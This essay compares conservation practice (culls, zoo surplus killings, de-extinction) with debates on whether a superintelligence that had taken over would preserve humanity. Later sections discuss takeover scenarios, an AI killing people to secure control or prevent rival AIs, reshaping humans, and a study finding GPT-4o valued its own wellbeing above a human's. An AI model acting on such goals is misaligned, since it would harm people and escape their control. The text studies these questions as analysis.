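Managers can sometimes avoid killing animals by moving them. In 2022 Malawi moved 263 elephants from Liwonde, a crowded park, to Kasungu, where poachers had left few. People around Kasungu say the elephants have since killed at least ten people. Relocation can also harm the elephants. Prithiviraj Fernando and colleagues tracked 12 males that Sri Lanka had moved into national parks, and reported in 2012 that some walked home and others wandered widely. The moved elephants were more likely to die than males left where they were, and they caused more trouble for people. Moving an elephant is also very expensive, and *Consequences Matter* (Johnson, Adams and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason managers cull elephants instead.

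Contraception is sometimes kinder. On Assateague Island, off Maryland, the National Park Service has darted wild mares with a contraceptive vaccine since 1994. A 2007 study found that mares treated for at least three years lived to about 20 on average, compared with about six for untreated mares. The difference is exaggerated because a mare had to survive for several years to count as long-treated, but pregnancy and nursing do wear mares down. Contraception has worked badly with other species.

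### Surplus animals in zoos

European zoos run joint breeding programmes for many species. A coordinator recommends which animals should breed, to keep as much genetic variety as possible in a small captive population. An animal with many relatives in the programme adds little variety but takes up as much room as any other.

In February 2014, staff at Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, dissected him in front of visitors, including children, and fed much of his body to the lions. Several people and zoos had offered to take him, including Yorkshire Wildlife Park. Bengt Holst, Copenhagen's scientific director, replied that the park already had Marius's brother and should use any spare place for a giraffe with rarer genes. He also argued against contraception, saying that it has harmful side effects and that animals should be able to raise young. Lesley Dickie, who then ran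 the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria, told the BBC that its members killed between 3,000 and 5,000 healthy animals a year, from tadpoles to giraffes.

In July 2025 Nuremberg Zoo shot surplus Guinea baboons for similar reasons. It had 43 of them in an enclosure designed for 25 adults and their young, and they were injuring one another in fights. Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management* says the zoo had been looking for alternatives since 2011. Other zoos had taken only 16 baboons in that time. Contraceptives that should have been temporary left females permanently infertile, so the zoo stopped using them in 2018. It received offers from four countries but says none came with adequate information or suitable conditions. One sanctuary director called the zoo's questions about living conditions insulting.

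Zoo staff and outside scientists drew up decision trees to choose which baboons would die, based on factors such as age, sex and fitness. They examined the chosen females to rule out pregnancy. The zoo killed 12 animals, gave tissue samples to researchers, removed the heads, hands and feet from six carcasses and fed those carcasses to predators, according to DW's *Germany* (2025).

Animal rights groups filed a criminal complaint, arguing that the killing broke animal protection law and that the zoo had mismanaged its breeding (Euronews, 2025). In *Baboon killing*, the German Animal Welfare Federation raises a more basic objection, questioning the purpose of a reserve population that can live only in zoos while its natural habitat keeps shrinking.

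The zoo argues that a reserve population must exist before anyone can use it. Zoos and private owners did save the European bison and Père David's deer by keeping such populations. Only 278 Guinea baboons live in the association's zoos. But the zoo concedes that nobody plans to release any baboons, because no suitable, safe land is available. The wild population may have fallen by 20% in 30 years, which is worrying, but the species is far from extinction. The zoo could have sterilised the whole group and let the baboons grow old. It rejected this because the group would have died out, and it has said that it may kill surplus baboons again.

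### Compassionate conservation and its critics

Some conservation scientists think it is wrong to sacrifice individual animals in this way. Their movement, compassionate conservation, has four principles: do no harm, individuals matter, include every animal whether or not it is native or rare, and aim for peaceful coexistence.

*Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* (Wallach, Batavia and colleagues, 2020) criticizes a common defense of killing animals for conservation. Conservationists often argue that they may kill animals because killing can be necessary to save a species. That conclusion requires a moral premise, that whatever is necessary to save a species is acceptable. Hardly anyone would apply this premise to people. Nobody would call it compassionate to cull humans, however humane the method or good the result. Conservationists therefore need a narrower premise,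 that such methods are acceptable if the victims are not human.

Wallach and colleagues reject that premise. They argue that any sentient animal is a person in the moral sense, meaning an individual with its own interests whom others should not treat merely as a means. They also doubt that killing works as often as managers assume. They say that managers run most lethal programmes without good evidence or even monitoring the results, and that some programmes have made extinction more likely by disrupting social groups and food webs.

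Critics answer that animals also suffer when people do nothing. Johnson and colleagues cite Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where mice that arrived with people kill nearly two million seabird chicks a year, often by gnawing them alive. In Australia, thousands of feral horses have starved where managers failed to cull them. Johnson and colleagues also reply to the charge that conservationists treat animals merely as means. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, they distinguish a scientist who ignores the suffering of laboratory animals from one who does the same research but tries hard to minimise the suffering. They argue that only the first treats the animals merely as means, and that conservationists who kill as humanely as they can resemble the second.

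The critics are right that refusing to kill doesn't spare animals from harm. But their argument doesn't answer the comparison with humans, since few people would accept a scientist killing human subjects, however gently. Most conservationists give animals a lower moral status than people, and their case would be clearer if they defended that openly. Killing can also fail. Conservationists dropped poison bait across Gough Island in 2021 to eliminate the mice, but some survived and bred.

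The movement's position on hard cases is unclear. Wallach and colleagues write that recognising animals as persons doesn't mean never harming one, yet Johnson and colleagues report that Wallach finds all killing for conservation unacceptable. Other authors have put hypothetical dilemmas to the movement, but Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues write in *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (2025) that they know of no reply.

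A third approach, conservation welfare, would permit killing if it reduced suffering overall. *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* points out that this could still let many animals suffer greatly for a larger total benefit, and that people can seldom predict that benefit. Bobier and Allen (2022), in *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice*, argue that the disagreement makes no practical difference. That is hard to believe in the case of the barred owls, because only one side would shoot them.

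The public is also divided over whether the interests of individual animals or of groups should come first when they clash. Mutinhima, Sibanda and colleagues (2025), in *International disparities in conservation priorities*, surveyed ten populations and found that support for individuals was strongest in British cities, while support for groups was strongest around Kariba in northern Zimbabwe, where people live alongside dangerous wildlife.

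### Species that need help indefinitely

Congress wrote the Endangered Species Act on the assumption that a species would eventually recover and then manage without special help. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) tested this by reviewing the government's recovery plans for listed species. They found that 84% of the species were "conservation reliant", meaning that even after meeting its recovery goals, each would need continued work of its own, such as killing its predators, burning its habitat or releasing captive-bred animals. The figure applies to listed species that have recovery plans (Goble, Wiens and Scott 2012).

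California condors show how much work it can take to keep a protected species alive in the wild. Only 22 were alive in 1982, and several hundred now fly free in the western United States and Mexico. They feed on carcasses, which often contain fragments of lead bullets, and lead poisoning kills more of them than anything else. Field crews therefore try to trap most of the birds at least once a year to test their blood, and treat the badly poisoned ones at a clinic. The condors also wear numbered wing tags. In practice, these wild birds are under permanent medical care, as are the mountain gorillas that vets treat in the Virungas. If hunters switched to copper bullets, most of the condors' care would be unnecessary.

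Other species need less handling but equally persistent care. *Managing Conservation Reliant Species* (Underwood, Silbernagle and colleagues, 2013) describes five Hawaiian waterbirds that depend on wetlands people protect and actively manage.

Recovery plans can overestimate how much help a species will need. Kirtland's warbler, a songbird that nests mainly in Michigan, seemed to depend on people trapping cowbirds, which lay their eggs in its nests. When managers stopped trapping in the 2010s, the cowbirds caused few problems. The warbler still needs foresters to plant jack pines, because it nests only in young ones and people now put out the fires that used to renew the forest.

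Long-term care can also work. Smith and colleagues found that several species they studied kept recovering during more than 50 years of management, though inbreeding may still harm them later. It is less certain that people will keep paying for this care. Scott and colleagues warned that if listed species are typical of all those in danger, the task will be overwhelming. The US government took Kirtland's warbler off the list in 2019 only after agencies had committed to continuing the planting.

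### How captivity changes animals

In 2016 Morgane Tidière and colleagues compared 59 mammal species and found that more than 80% lived longer in zoos than in the wild, with the largest gains among small, short-lived animals. Elephants are an exception. Ros Clubb and colleagues reported in 2008 that female African elephants born in European zoos had a median lifespan of about 17 years, compared with 56 years in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, or 36 if deaths caused by people are included. Zoos have since improved their care, and the study relied partly on old records, but the gap was very large.

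Clubb and Mason found in 2003 that zoo carnivores pace more and lose more of their young if their species roams widely in the wild. The typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth the size of the species' smallest wild range.

Captivity also changes the species over generations. Animals that would die in the wild survive and breed, so traits that suit a cage or tank become more common. Hitoshi Araki and colleagues studied steelhead trout from Oregon hatcheries and estimated in 2007 that each generation of captive rearing reduced the fish's breeding success in the wild by about 40%. At that rate, two generations would reduce it to about 36% of the original level. Most animals probably lose fitness more slowly. Captive-bred orange-bellied parrots, an Australian species that migrates across the sea from Tasmania, have developed differently shaped wings, and young birds with these wings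 are less likely to survive after release.

Animals can also lose what they learn from one another. Young male regent honeyeaters, another rare Australian bird, learn to sing from older males. So few are left that some males learn other species' songs instead. In 2021, Ross Crates and colleagues found that about 12% of wild males sang these songs and were less likely to find a mate. Zoo-bred males didn't sing their own species' song properly either, so keepers have tried to teach them with recordings and experienced tutors. *Animal cultures matter for conservation, but also to animals* argues that such traditions deserve protection for the animals' own sake. It adds that culling, relocation and captive breeding often break up the social relationships through which animals learn.

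### How much room great apes have left

Most great apes still live in the wild, but in a smaller area than they once did. In prehistoric times orangutans lived from southern China to Java, but now they survive only on Borneo and in northern Sumatra. Chimpanzees have disappeared from four of the 25 African countries where they once lived. Nobody mapped the apes' ranges before people began to reduce them, so estimates of the share they still occupy are rough.

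Recent habitat losses are easier to measure. In 2012 Jessica Junker and colleagues used ape surveys and data on forest and human population to estimate how much suitable habitat apes had lost between the 1990s and the 2000s. Cross River gorillas had lost 59%, eastern gorillas 52%, western gorillas 32%, bonobos 29%, central chimpanzees 17% and western chimpanzees 11%. These figures measure only the loss of places where apes could live, and hunters have killed off the apes in some of the places that remain.

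Mountain gorillas, the best protected gorillas, live in two forests that total about 800 square kilometres, roughly half the area of Greater London. Farmland surrounds both forests, so the gorillas have almost nowhere to go as their numbers grow. Western lowland gorillas have far more room, but about 80% of them live outside protected areas, according to a 2018 survey led by Samantha Strindberg.

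### Gene banks and "dire wolves"

Conservationists also preserve species as frozen cells, sperm, eggs and seeds. The San Diego Zoo's Frozen Zoo has stored animal cells for about 50 years. In the 1980s, when the black-footed ferret was nearly extinct, it froze cells from a ferret called Willa. All the black-footed ferrets alive in 2019 descended from seven other animals. Scientists have since cloned Willa, and in 2024 one of the clones gave birth, which brought lost genetic variety back into the breeding programme. But wild ferrets still catch plague and go hungry where ranchers have poisoned the prairie dogs they eat, and frozen cells can't help with either problem.

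In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out about 12,000 years ago. It had edited the DNA of grey wolf cells and cloned the cells to produce three white pups. Fifteen of the 20 edits copied variants found in dire wolves, according to The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*. One gene linked to the dire wolf's pale coat can make grey wolves deaf and blind, so the company produced the white fur another way.

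Futurism's *Conservation Consternation* reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared the endangered species list to the Hotel California because "once a species enters, they never leave", and blamed this on a preference for regulation over innovation. According to Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes*, he also told his staff that people upset about losing a species now have a chance to bring it back: "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal." Public Domain also reported that North Dakota had invested $3 million in Colossal while Burgum was governor. The company said its dealings with him were routine.

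The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, whose biologists specialise in wolves and their relatives, rejected the company's claim. It concluded in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the pups were neither dire wolves nor adequate stand-ins for them. Dire wolves differed from grey wolves in thousands of genes, and the mammoths and giant ground sloths they lived among are extinct. Nic Rawlence, a geneticist at the University of Otago, asked in Discover Wildlife's *Dire wolf 'de-extinction'* how the pups would learn to be dire wolves. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later described the animals as "grey wolves with 20 edits" and said the company had never hidden this (Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*).

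Even a perfect copy wouldn't support Burgum's argument, because a resurrected population would face the same threats as the original. The specialist group accepts that gene editing might one day remove harmful mutations from small, inbred populations. But it worries that talk of reversing extinction makes saving living species seem less urgent, and it warned that the dire wolf project could weaken protection for grey wolves. Scott and colleagues' results also suggest that so many species stay on the list simply because most of them still need help.

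Colossal Biosciences says it wants to add to existing conservation work. Its *Alignment of Colossal's Dire Wolf De-Extinction Project with IUCN SSC Guiding Principles* describes the wolves mainly as a way to develop tools for other species. Some conservationists have been willing to work with the company. In September 2026, its charitable foundation began a $4 million partnership with the IUCN's Species Survival Commission, to which the canid specialists belong (Colossal Biosciences, *IUCN Species Survival Commission and Colossal Foundation Launch $4 Million Partnership*, 2026).

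The US government had gone further in June, when it agreed to work with Colossal to freeze cells and tissue from threatened species (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Department of the Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation*, 2026). The agreement commits no federal money. Colossal hopes to store samples from every animal and plant that the Endangered Species Act protects. Zimmer and Einhorn (2026) report that the agreement lasts five years and that either side can end it sooner. Colossal may use the samples to develop biotechnology and will keep everything it collected at its own expense if the agreement ends.

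Oliver Ryder, a geneticist who works on the Frozen Zoo, said it was risky to entrust the samples to Colossal, a for-profit company with such a short history. Ben Lamm, Colossal's chief executive, answered that a well-funded company is more likely to preserve the samples for a long time. Colossal was five years old, and its revenue at the time came from cloning pets and horses.

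## Would a small amount of care be enough to save humanity?

People have kept gorillas, condors and bison alive at a cost most taxpayers never notice. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, thinks a superintelligence could preserve humanity using a far smaller share of its resources, so even a trace of concern for people might be enough. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such an AI would probably act on its concern in some way people would hate. The two argued about this online in 2023, and others have continued the debate.

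Christiano and Soares both expect an AI takeover to be terrible. Christiano estimated that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He was disputing claims that the figure was close to 99%, and said that even 10% would be unacceptable. They also agree that an AI with no concern for people, and nothing to gain from sparing them, could kill them as a side effect of using the planet. They disagree about how likely it is that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would care about people a little, and about how it would treat them if it did.

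### The price of sunlight

Some optimists argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), answers them with a calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap. Earth catches as much light as a disc of its own radius *R*, out of all the light crossing a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance to the Sun:

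πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ (6.4 million m ÷ 300 billion m)² ≈ 4.5 parts in 10 billion

When Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, was worth $170 billion, the same share of his fortune was about $77. He could easily afford to send a stranger that much, but he doesn't. Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to want all the light they can get, because a company whose AI was content with a few gigawatts would replace it with a more ambitious and profitable one.

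Critics replied that Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a species, and that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. Neither objection refutes Yudkowsky's narrow point that whether Arnault spends the $77 depends far more on what he wants than on how rich he is. An AI that did want people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts.

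| Share of the Sun's output | Power in terawatts | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 380,000 | All the sunlight Earth receives, twice over |
| A trillionth | 380 | 0.2% of Earth's sunlight, or about 20 times the energy people use now |
| Two thousandths of a trillionth | 0.8 | The energy human bodies use |

An AI willing to give up a billionth of the Sun's output could leave Earth its normal sunlight, as long as it kept the waste heat from its solar collectors away from the planet. If it gave up only a trillionth, the oceans would freeze and the forests would die, but people might survive in heated shelters and grow crops under lamps.

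### Why timing matters

In the long run a superintelligence could use the light of many other stars, so the sunlight it left for Earth would be a negligible share of its energy. Delay would be a larger drawback. Christiano pointed out that an AI building industry on Earth as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. He guessed that keeping the planet habitable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year.

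Delay would lose an AI resources because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year, so a month's delay would lose an AI about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever reach. That falls within Christiano's estimate that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. At Ord's rate, an AI willing to give up a trillionth could wait a little less than two days.

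These shares are tiny because they compare humanity's needs with resources the AI doesn't have yet. While all its industry is still on Earth, people take up land it could use, and farmland alone covers about a third of the world's land. A millionth of the land is only about 150 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the mountain gorillas' habitat, and a trillionth is roughly half a tennis court. If an AI set aside a fixed share of what it owned at each moment, it would have to care a great deal about people for them to survive this period.

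A patient AI could regard the early sacrifice as small compared with its later wealth, but an impatient AI would not. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of all it hoped for by nearly a tenth of a percent, about 50 million times the patient AI's loss from the same delay. Humans are usually at least that impatient.

Competition could have the same effect. An AI that paused for a month while its rivals expanded might lose most of what it could have had. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also thought a relatively weak AI might kill many people during the takeover, to carry out threats or because it couldn't otherwise be sure of controlling them.

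Soares doubted that fights over resources would last long, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. But he thought the AI would have another reason to kill people, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. The researcher Carl Shulman, who largely sided with Christiano, answered that guarding people would also take few resources. He argued that several superintelligent guards for every person need not use much energy compared with the person's own body.

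### One example of a powerful mind

Christiano uses "kindness" in a special sense, for the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker agents want.
2. Humans are the only example anyone has of a mind with great power over others.
3. Nobody should therefore be nearly certain that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which is a million times less.

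A trillionth of world output is about $110 a year for the whole of humanity. Christiano pointed out that people would spend more than that on many things, including the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they doubt exist. He also thought that minds form preferences in messy ways, and that an AI would have interacted with the civilisation that made it. He could think of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that the AI would be completely indifferent to that civilisation.

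One example is weak evidence about minds in general, but Christiano needed only weak evidence because he was arguing against near-certainty. His argument doesn't show that an AI's small preference about people would be friendly. As Christiano said, if sparing people takes almost no resources, even a slight dislike of them could be enough for an AI not to spare them.

### Caring about people and changing them

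Soares doubted the first step, that people who care about an animal simply want it to get what it wants. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but would rather spend the money in a way that eventually led them to become wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. His concern for fish was mixed with his other values, so he would want to change them.

Soares made the same point about nature as a whole. People with unlimited power who chose to preserve the environment might still end the suffering of wild animals or rearrange the landscape to suit their taste. An AI that treated humanity this way would end up with only something resembling humanity. Soares argued that few of the many ways to "satisfy people's preferences" leave existing people alive and well. An AI could change what people want until they are content with what they have, or fill the world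 with simpler beings that are easier to please.

Christiano replied that this misdescribes how people care about animals. He said that people who care about cows want the actual cows to get what the cows want, and would not be satisfied with cow-shaped objects that looked better. They try to avoid doing anything the cows would regard as perverse if they understood it. If the cows could object, people who sincerely wanted to help would listen and change course. Humans could object, and a superintelligence would understand them.

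A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely believe that the best possible future is one in which a superintelligence turns them all, including their children, into paperclips. They would object strongly to any interference, but the commenter predicted that many humans would want to intervene by force. If so, people's own values limit how far they listen to others' objections. An AI might find some ordinary human practice as appalling as most people would find the paperclip plan.

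By the end of the exchange, Soares gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep humans around, but he expected it to alter them. In 2025 he wrote that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably become distorted, and that the people now alive would probably not be what best satisfied those preferences. In his view, the best a rogue superintelligence would offer humanity is something like life as zoo animals.

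### Does slight care buy a small share?

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the dispute is Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, who largely agrees with Christiano. He thinks an AI that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8).

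Greenblatt then allows for stronger motives, for an AI that actively wanted people dead, and for deaths during the takeover itself. He ends with a 25% chance of extinction, and estimates that about 35% of people would die if humanity survived:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and the result depends heavily on his 85% estimate of the chance that the AI would care at least slightly. A reader who accepted his general approach put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the result of the first calculation from 70% to 12%.

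Greenblatt counts changing someone without consent into a very different person as death, so his total includes some of the outcomes Soares expects. He also warns that an AI with only a slight motive to preserve humanity might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and keeping people only as digital copies perhaps a trillionth.

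One of his critics thinks the calculation wrongly assumes that an AI would spend resources on humans in proportion to how much it values them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still choose an extra galaxy over Earth every time. A billionth of its resources might be a very large amount, and it would have other uses for it.

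Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, one that leads someone to set aside a small share of their wealth however rich they become. He found this kind of caring natural, since even people who try to maximise the total good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics thought an advanced AI would be unlikely to share this human habit. Another commenter added that an AI might care about a vast number of other things just as much as about humanity, and that giving a billionth of its resources to each of a billion causes would use them all up.

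This disagreement matters more than exactly how much sunlight an AI would give up to preserve humanity. If an AI cares in the way Greenblatt describes, preserving humanity takes a smaller share of its resources as those resources grow. But having more resources makes no difference to an AI that chooses as the fruit buyer does, because it always compares keeping Earth with the next-best use of the same matter.

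### Anaesthetic for the screwworm

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, addresses the hope that an AI would conserve humans as humans conserve nature. They mainly reply that an AI would have strange desires of its own and probably no wish to conserve anything, but they also consider what would follow if it did have a humanlike wish to conserve.

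Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people preserve the parts of nature that appeal to their other values. People campaign to save pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity, and many would be glad to see malaria mosquitoes go extinct. Screwworm larvae eat living flesh, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people with advanced enough technology would at least edit the larvae to release an anaesthetic, or have them grow in plants instead. An AI might feel the same way about some human states of mind, and preserve a new breed of humans without loneliness, or without music.

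The example works because the editing is well meant. A screwworm with anaesthetic would cause less suffering, and the people who designed it could truthfully say they had preserved the species. But the case is unusual because the screwworm harms other animals and the edit would protect them. Loneliness mostly hurts the person who feels it, so an AI that removed it would be acting more like Soares with his fish.

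Musk hopes that a curious AI would keep humanity because humans are interesting. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could learn about the world without feeling anything like curiosity. If it did want fascinating minds to study, they argue, it could almost certainly build some more fascinating than ours. An AI that valued humans as part of its history could keep a record of how their atoms had been arranged instead of keeping them alive.

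In their most plausible story of survival, an AI stores such records and one day sells them to aliens, who run copies of people for their own purposes. Christiano and Greenblatt give more weight to outside incentives of this kind. Humans would give a great deal to survive, so an AI might spare them in case it later met someone who would reward it for doing so. But a buyer might be content with a recording, and an AI that expected such a buyer would have no reason to let people live in the meantime.

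Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that niceness varies along a single scale. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they argue that behaving nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice, and that such an AI can't be counted on to give humanity a respectable share of the future. It could have many reasons for behaving well today, and most of them would not lead it to look after people once it had all the power.

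### Peace without kindness

Other optimists think humanity could survive without an AI's kindness, because most species coexist without one wiping out another, even when their interests differ. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among them, although the wolves could easily take their young. The wolves catch rodents much more successfully among the monkeys than on their own, which gives them a reason to leave the young alone. People keep bees for pollination, avoid jellyfish because fighting them would be more trouble than swimming elsewhere, and ignore plankton. On this view, an AI would most likely cooperate with humanity, avoid it or ignore it. Its greater abilities would make it easier to kill people, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them.

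Cooperation lasts only while the weaker party has something to offer. The economic law of comparative advantage can make this look like a small worry, because it shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them and Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades some for Freedonia's buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

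But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians continue to exist. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia might gain even more by taking their land for its own use. As Yudkowsky points out, the law didn't protect horses from the glue factory or Native Americans from European settlers. Horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed.

Humans benefit from bees but have not protected all of them. Farmers look after honeybees as livestock, but several species of wild bee have declined badly, even though wild bees also pollinate crops. The rusty patched bumblebee has disappeared from most of its former range in North America.

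Indifference is the most common relationship between people and other species, so counting peaceful cases is misleading. Plankton are mostly safe from people because people want little from the open ocean. People weren't hostile to forest animals either, but many still lost their habitat. The more of the planet a powerful species uses, the fewer other species it can leave alone. If an AI wanted all the Sun's light, its indifference would protect almost no one.

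### How people have behaved

Conservation spending fits Christiano's numbers better than his description of what the money is for. Even spending on particular species comes to one or two millionths of world output, far more than a trillionth. But most conservation money serves people's tastes and needs, or protects populations, sometimes at the expense of individual animals. Vets who treat snared gorillas and donors who feed the retired laboratory chimpanzees in Liberia come closer to what Christiano means by kindness. Nobody seems to have worked out whether such spending reaches a millionth of world output.

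Most threatened species also get nothing, even though the average amount per species is generous, which fits the objection that a small share has to be divided among many causes. Humanity would have a better claim on an AI's attention than most frogs have on ours, because humans would have made the AI. Christiano thinks people won't kill animals they care about for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. But hardly anyone cared about the condor louse, and biologists seem to have wiped it out even though keeping some alive would have taken very little effort.

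Greenblatt's list of ways that slight care could fall short includes a similar failure, in which an AI cares a little about people but never gets round to acting on it. According to the Redwood Research notes, human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, though an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at it.

The record supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people preserve species selectively. It gives less support to their claim that people would redesign what they preserve if they could. Conservationists have usually tried to keep wild animals as they were, for example by keeping a pedigree book for bison and teaching honeyeaters to sing. Specialists have debated wiping out the screwworm rather than altering it to cause no pain. People have changed animals far more when they wanted to use or enjoy them, as with dogs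 and cattle. But conservationists have had precise gene-editing tools for little more than a decade, so they have held back partly because they lacked the means.

Christiano claims that people would change course if the creature they were helping objected. Animals can't object in words, so a test of this claim has to come from how people have treated other people. From 1879, the US government sent many Native American children to distant boarding schools that cut their hair and punished them for speaking their own languages. Many reformers who supported the schools believed they were saving the children. Parents made their objections clear, and in 1895 the army imprisoned 19 Hopi men on Alcatraz after their community resisted the government's programme, including its schools. The government eventually changed course, as Christiano would expect, but Native American parents did not gain the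 legal right to refuse such schools until 1978.

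## How AI's position over humans would differ from ours over animals

Humans living under a superintelligence would differ from animals living under humans in several respects. One is that humans could say what was wrong with their treatment, as Hopi parents could with the schools, while a gorilla can't tell a warden what is wrong with a park. Some differences affect whether an AI would preserve humanity at all, and others affect how long it would do so or how well people would live. Most would help people in one way and hurt them in another.

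### Where an AI's values would come from

Human care for animals probably grew out of care for other humans. People evolved to look after helpless infants, and animals with large eyes and round faces trigger some of the same feelings. Religion, children's books and wildlife films have since extended those feelings to animals that look less like infants, such as whales. AI systems have a different history. Developers train a language model to predict human writing, then reward it for answers people approve of.

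People choose what AI systems learn from, whereas gorillas had no influence on how humans turned out, and this difference could work in humanity's favour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI has no intrinsic reason to want to dominate or exterminate humans, so the practical danger is that it will harm them inadvertently while pursuing the goals its users gave it. Inadvertent harm could still lead to extinction, since people seldom meant to exterminate the species they wiped out.

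The human writing that AI systems learn from expresses a wide range of attitudes to animals, including appeals to protect gorillas and recipes for veal. A system that developers reward for pleasing people might learn to seek approval rather than to care about anyone, and it would have no use for approval once nobody could retrain it.

### How current models weigh animals, people and other AIs

Researchers have started to measure which attitudes models have absorbed. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models correctly labelled 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but rated only 34% as morally wrong. They rated fur as wrong more often than meat, as people in Western countries tend to.

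Seven models also had to decide whom to rescue. They nearly always saved one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults showed. But when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, none of the models preferred the human, and five of the seven preferred an abler chimpanzee to a less able human. American respondents chose the human every time. If models value beings by their mental abilities, they would favor people over pigs but not over a superintelligence. The result is tentative, because the questions drew attention to mental ability and the models had probably seen these surveys in training.

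Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared humans with AI systems directly. They made models choose repeatedly between two outcomes, each a number *N* of some good, such as lives saved in a country. For each good they then fitted a curve for how much the model valued it:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two amounts are worth the same when their curves reach the same height. If two goods share the same *a*, one unit of the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second. Measured this way, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some humans. It also valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

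The last finding may come from the forced-choice format. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference between countries, it did so in every comparison. The paper didn't repeat the comparison between humans and AIs. Forced choices seem to hide indifference in other models too. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers 24 models, 48% to 100% of stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model, when the question allowed neutral answers. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies forced choices to newer models, but it ranks only people, companies and countries.

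Even if an AI ranks outcomes consistently, the ranking may not affect its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models rank outcomes that included saving the lives of various animal species. The rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays and other texts for a competition, on the understanding that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, about chance. Urging a model to do well produced the better text 77% of the time.

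Other studies record what models do when animals' interests conflict with a task. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided attractions that exploit animals 64.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 19% of the time, while choosing at random would have avoided them 65% of the time. Chance is a demanding baseline here, because the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request. Avoidance rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places.

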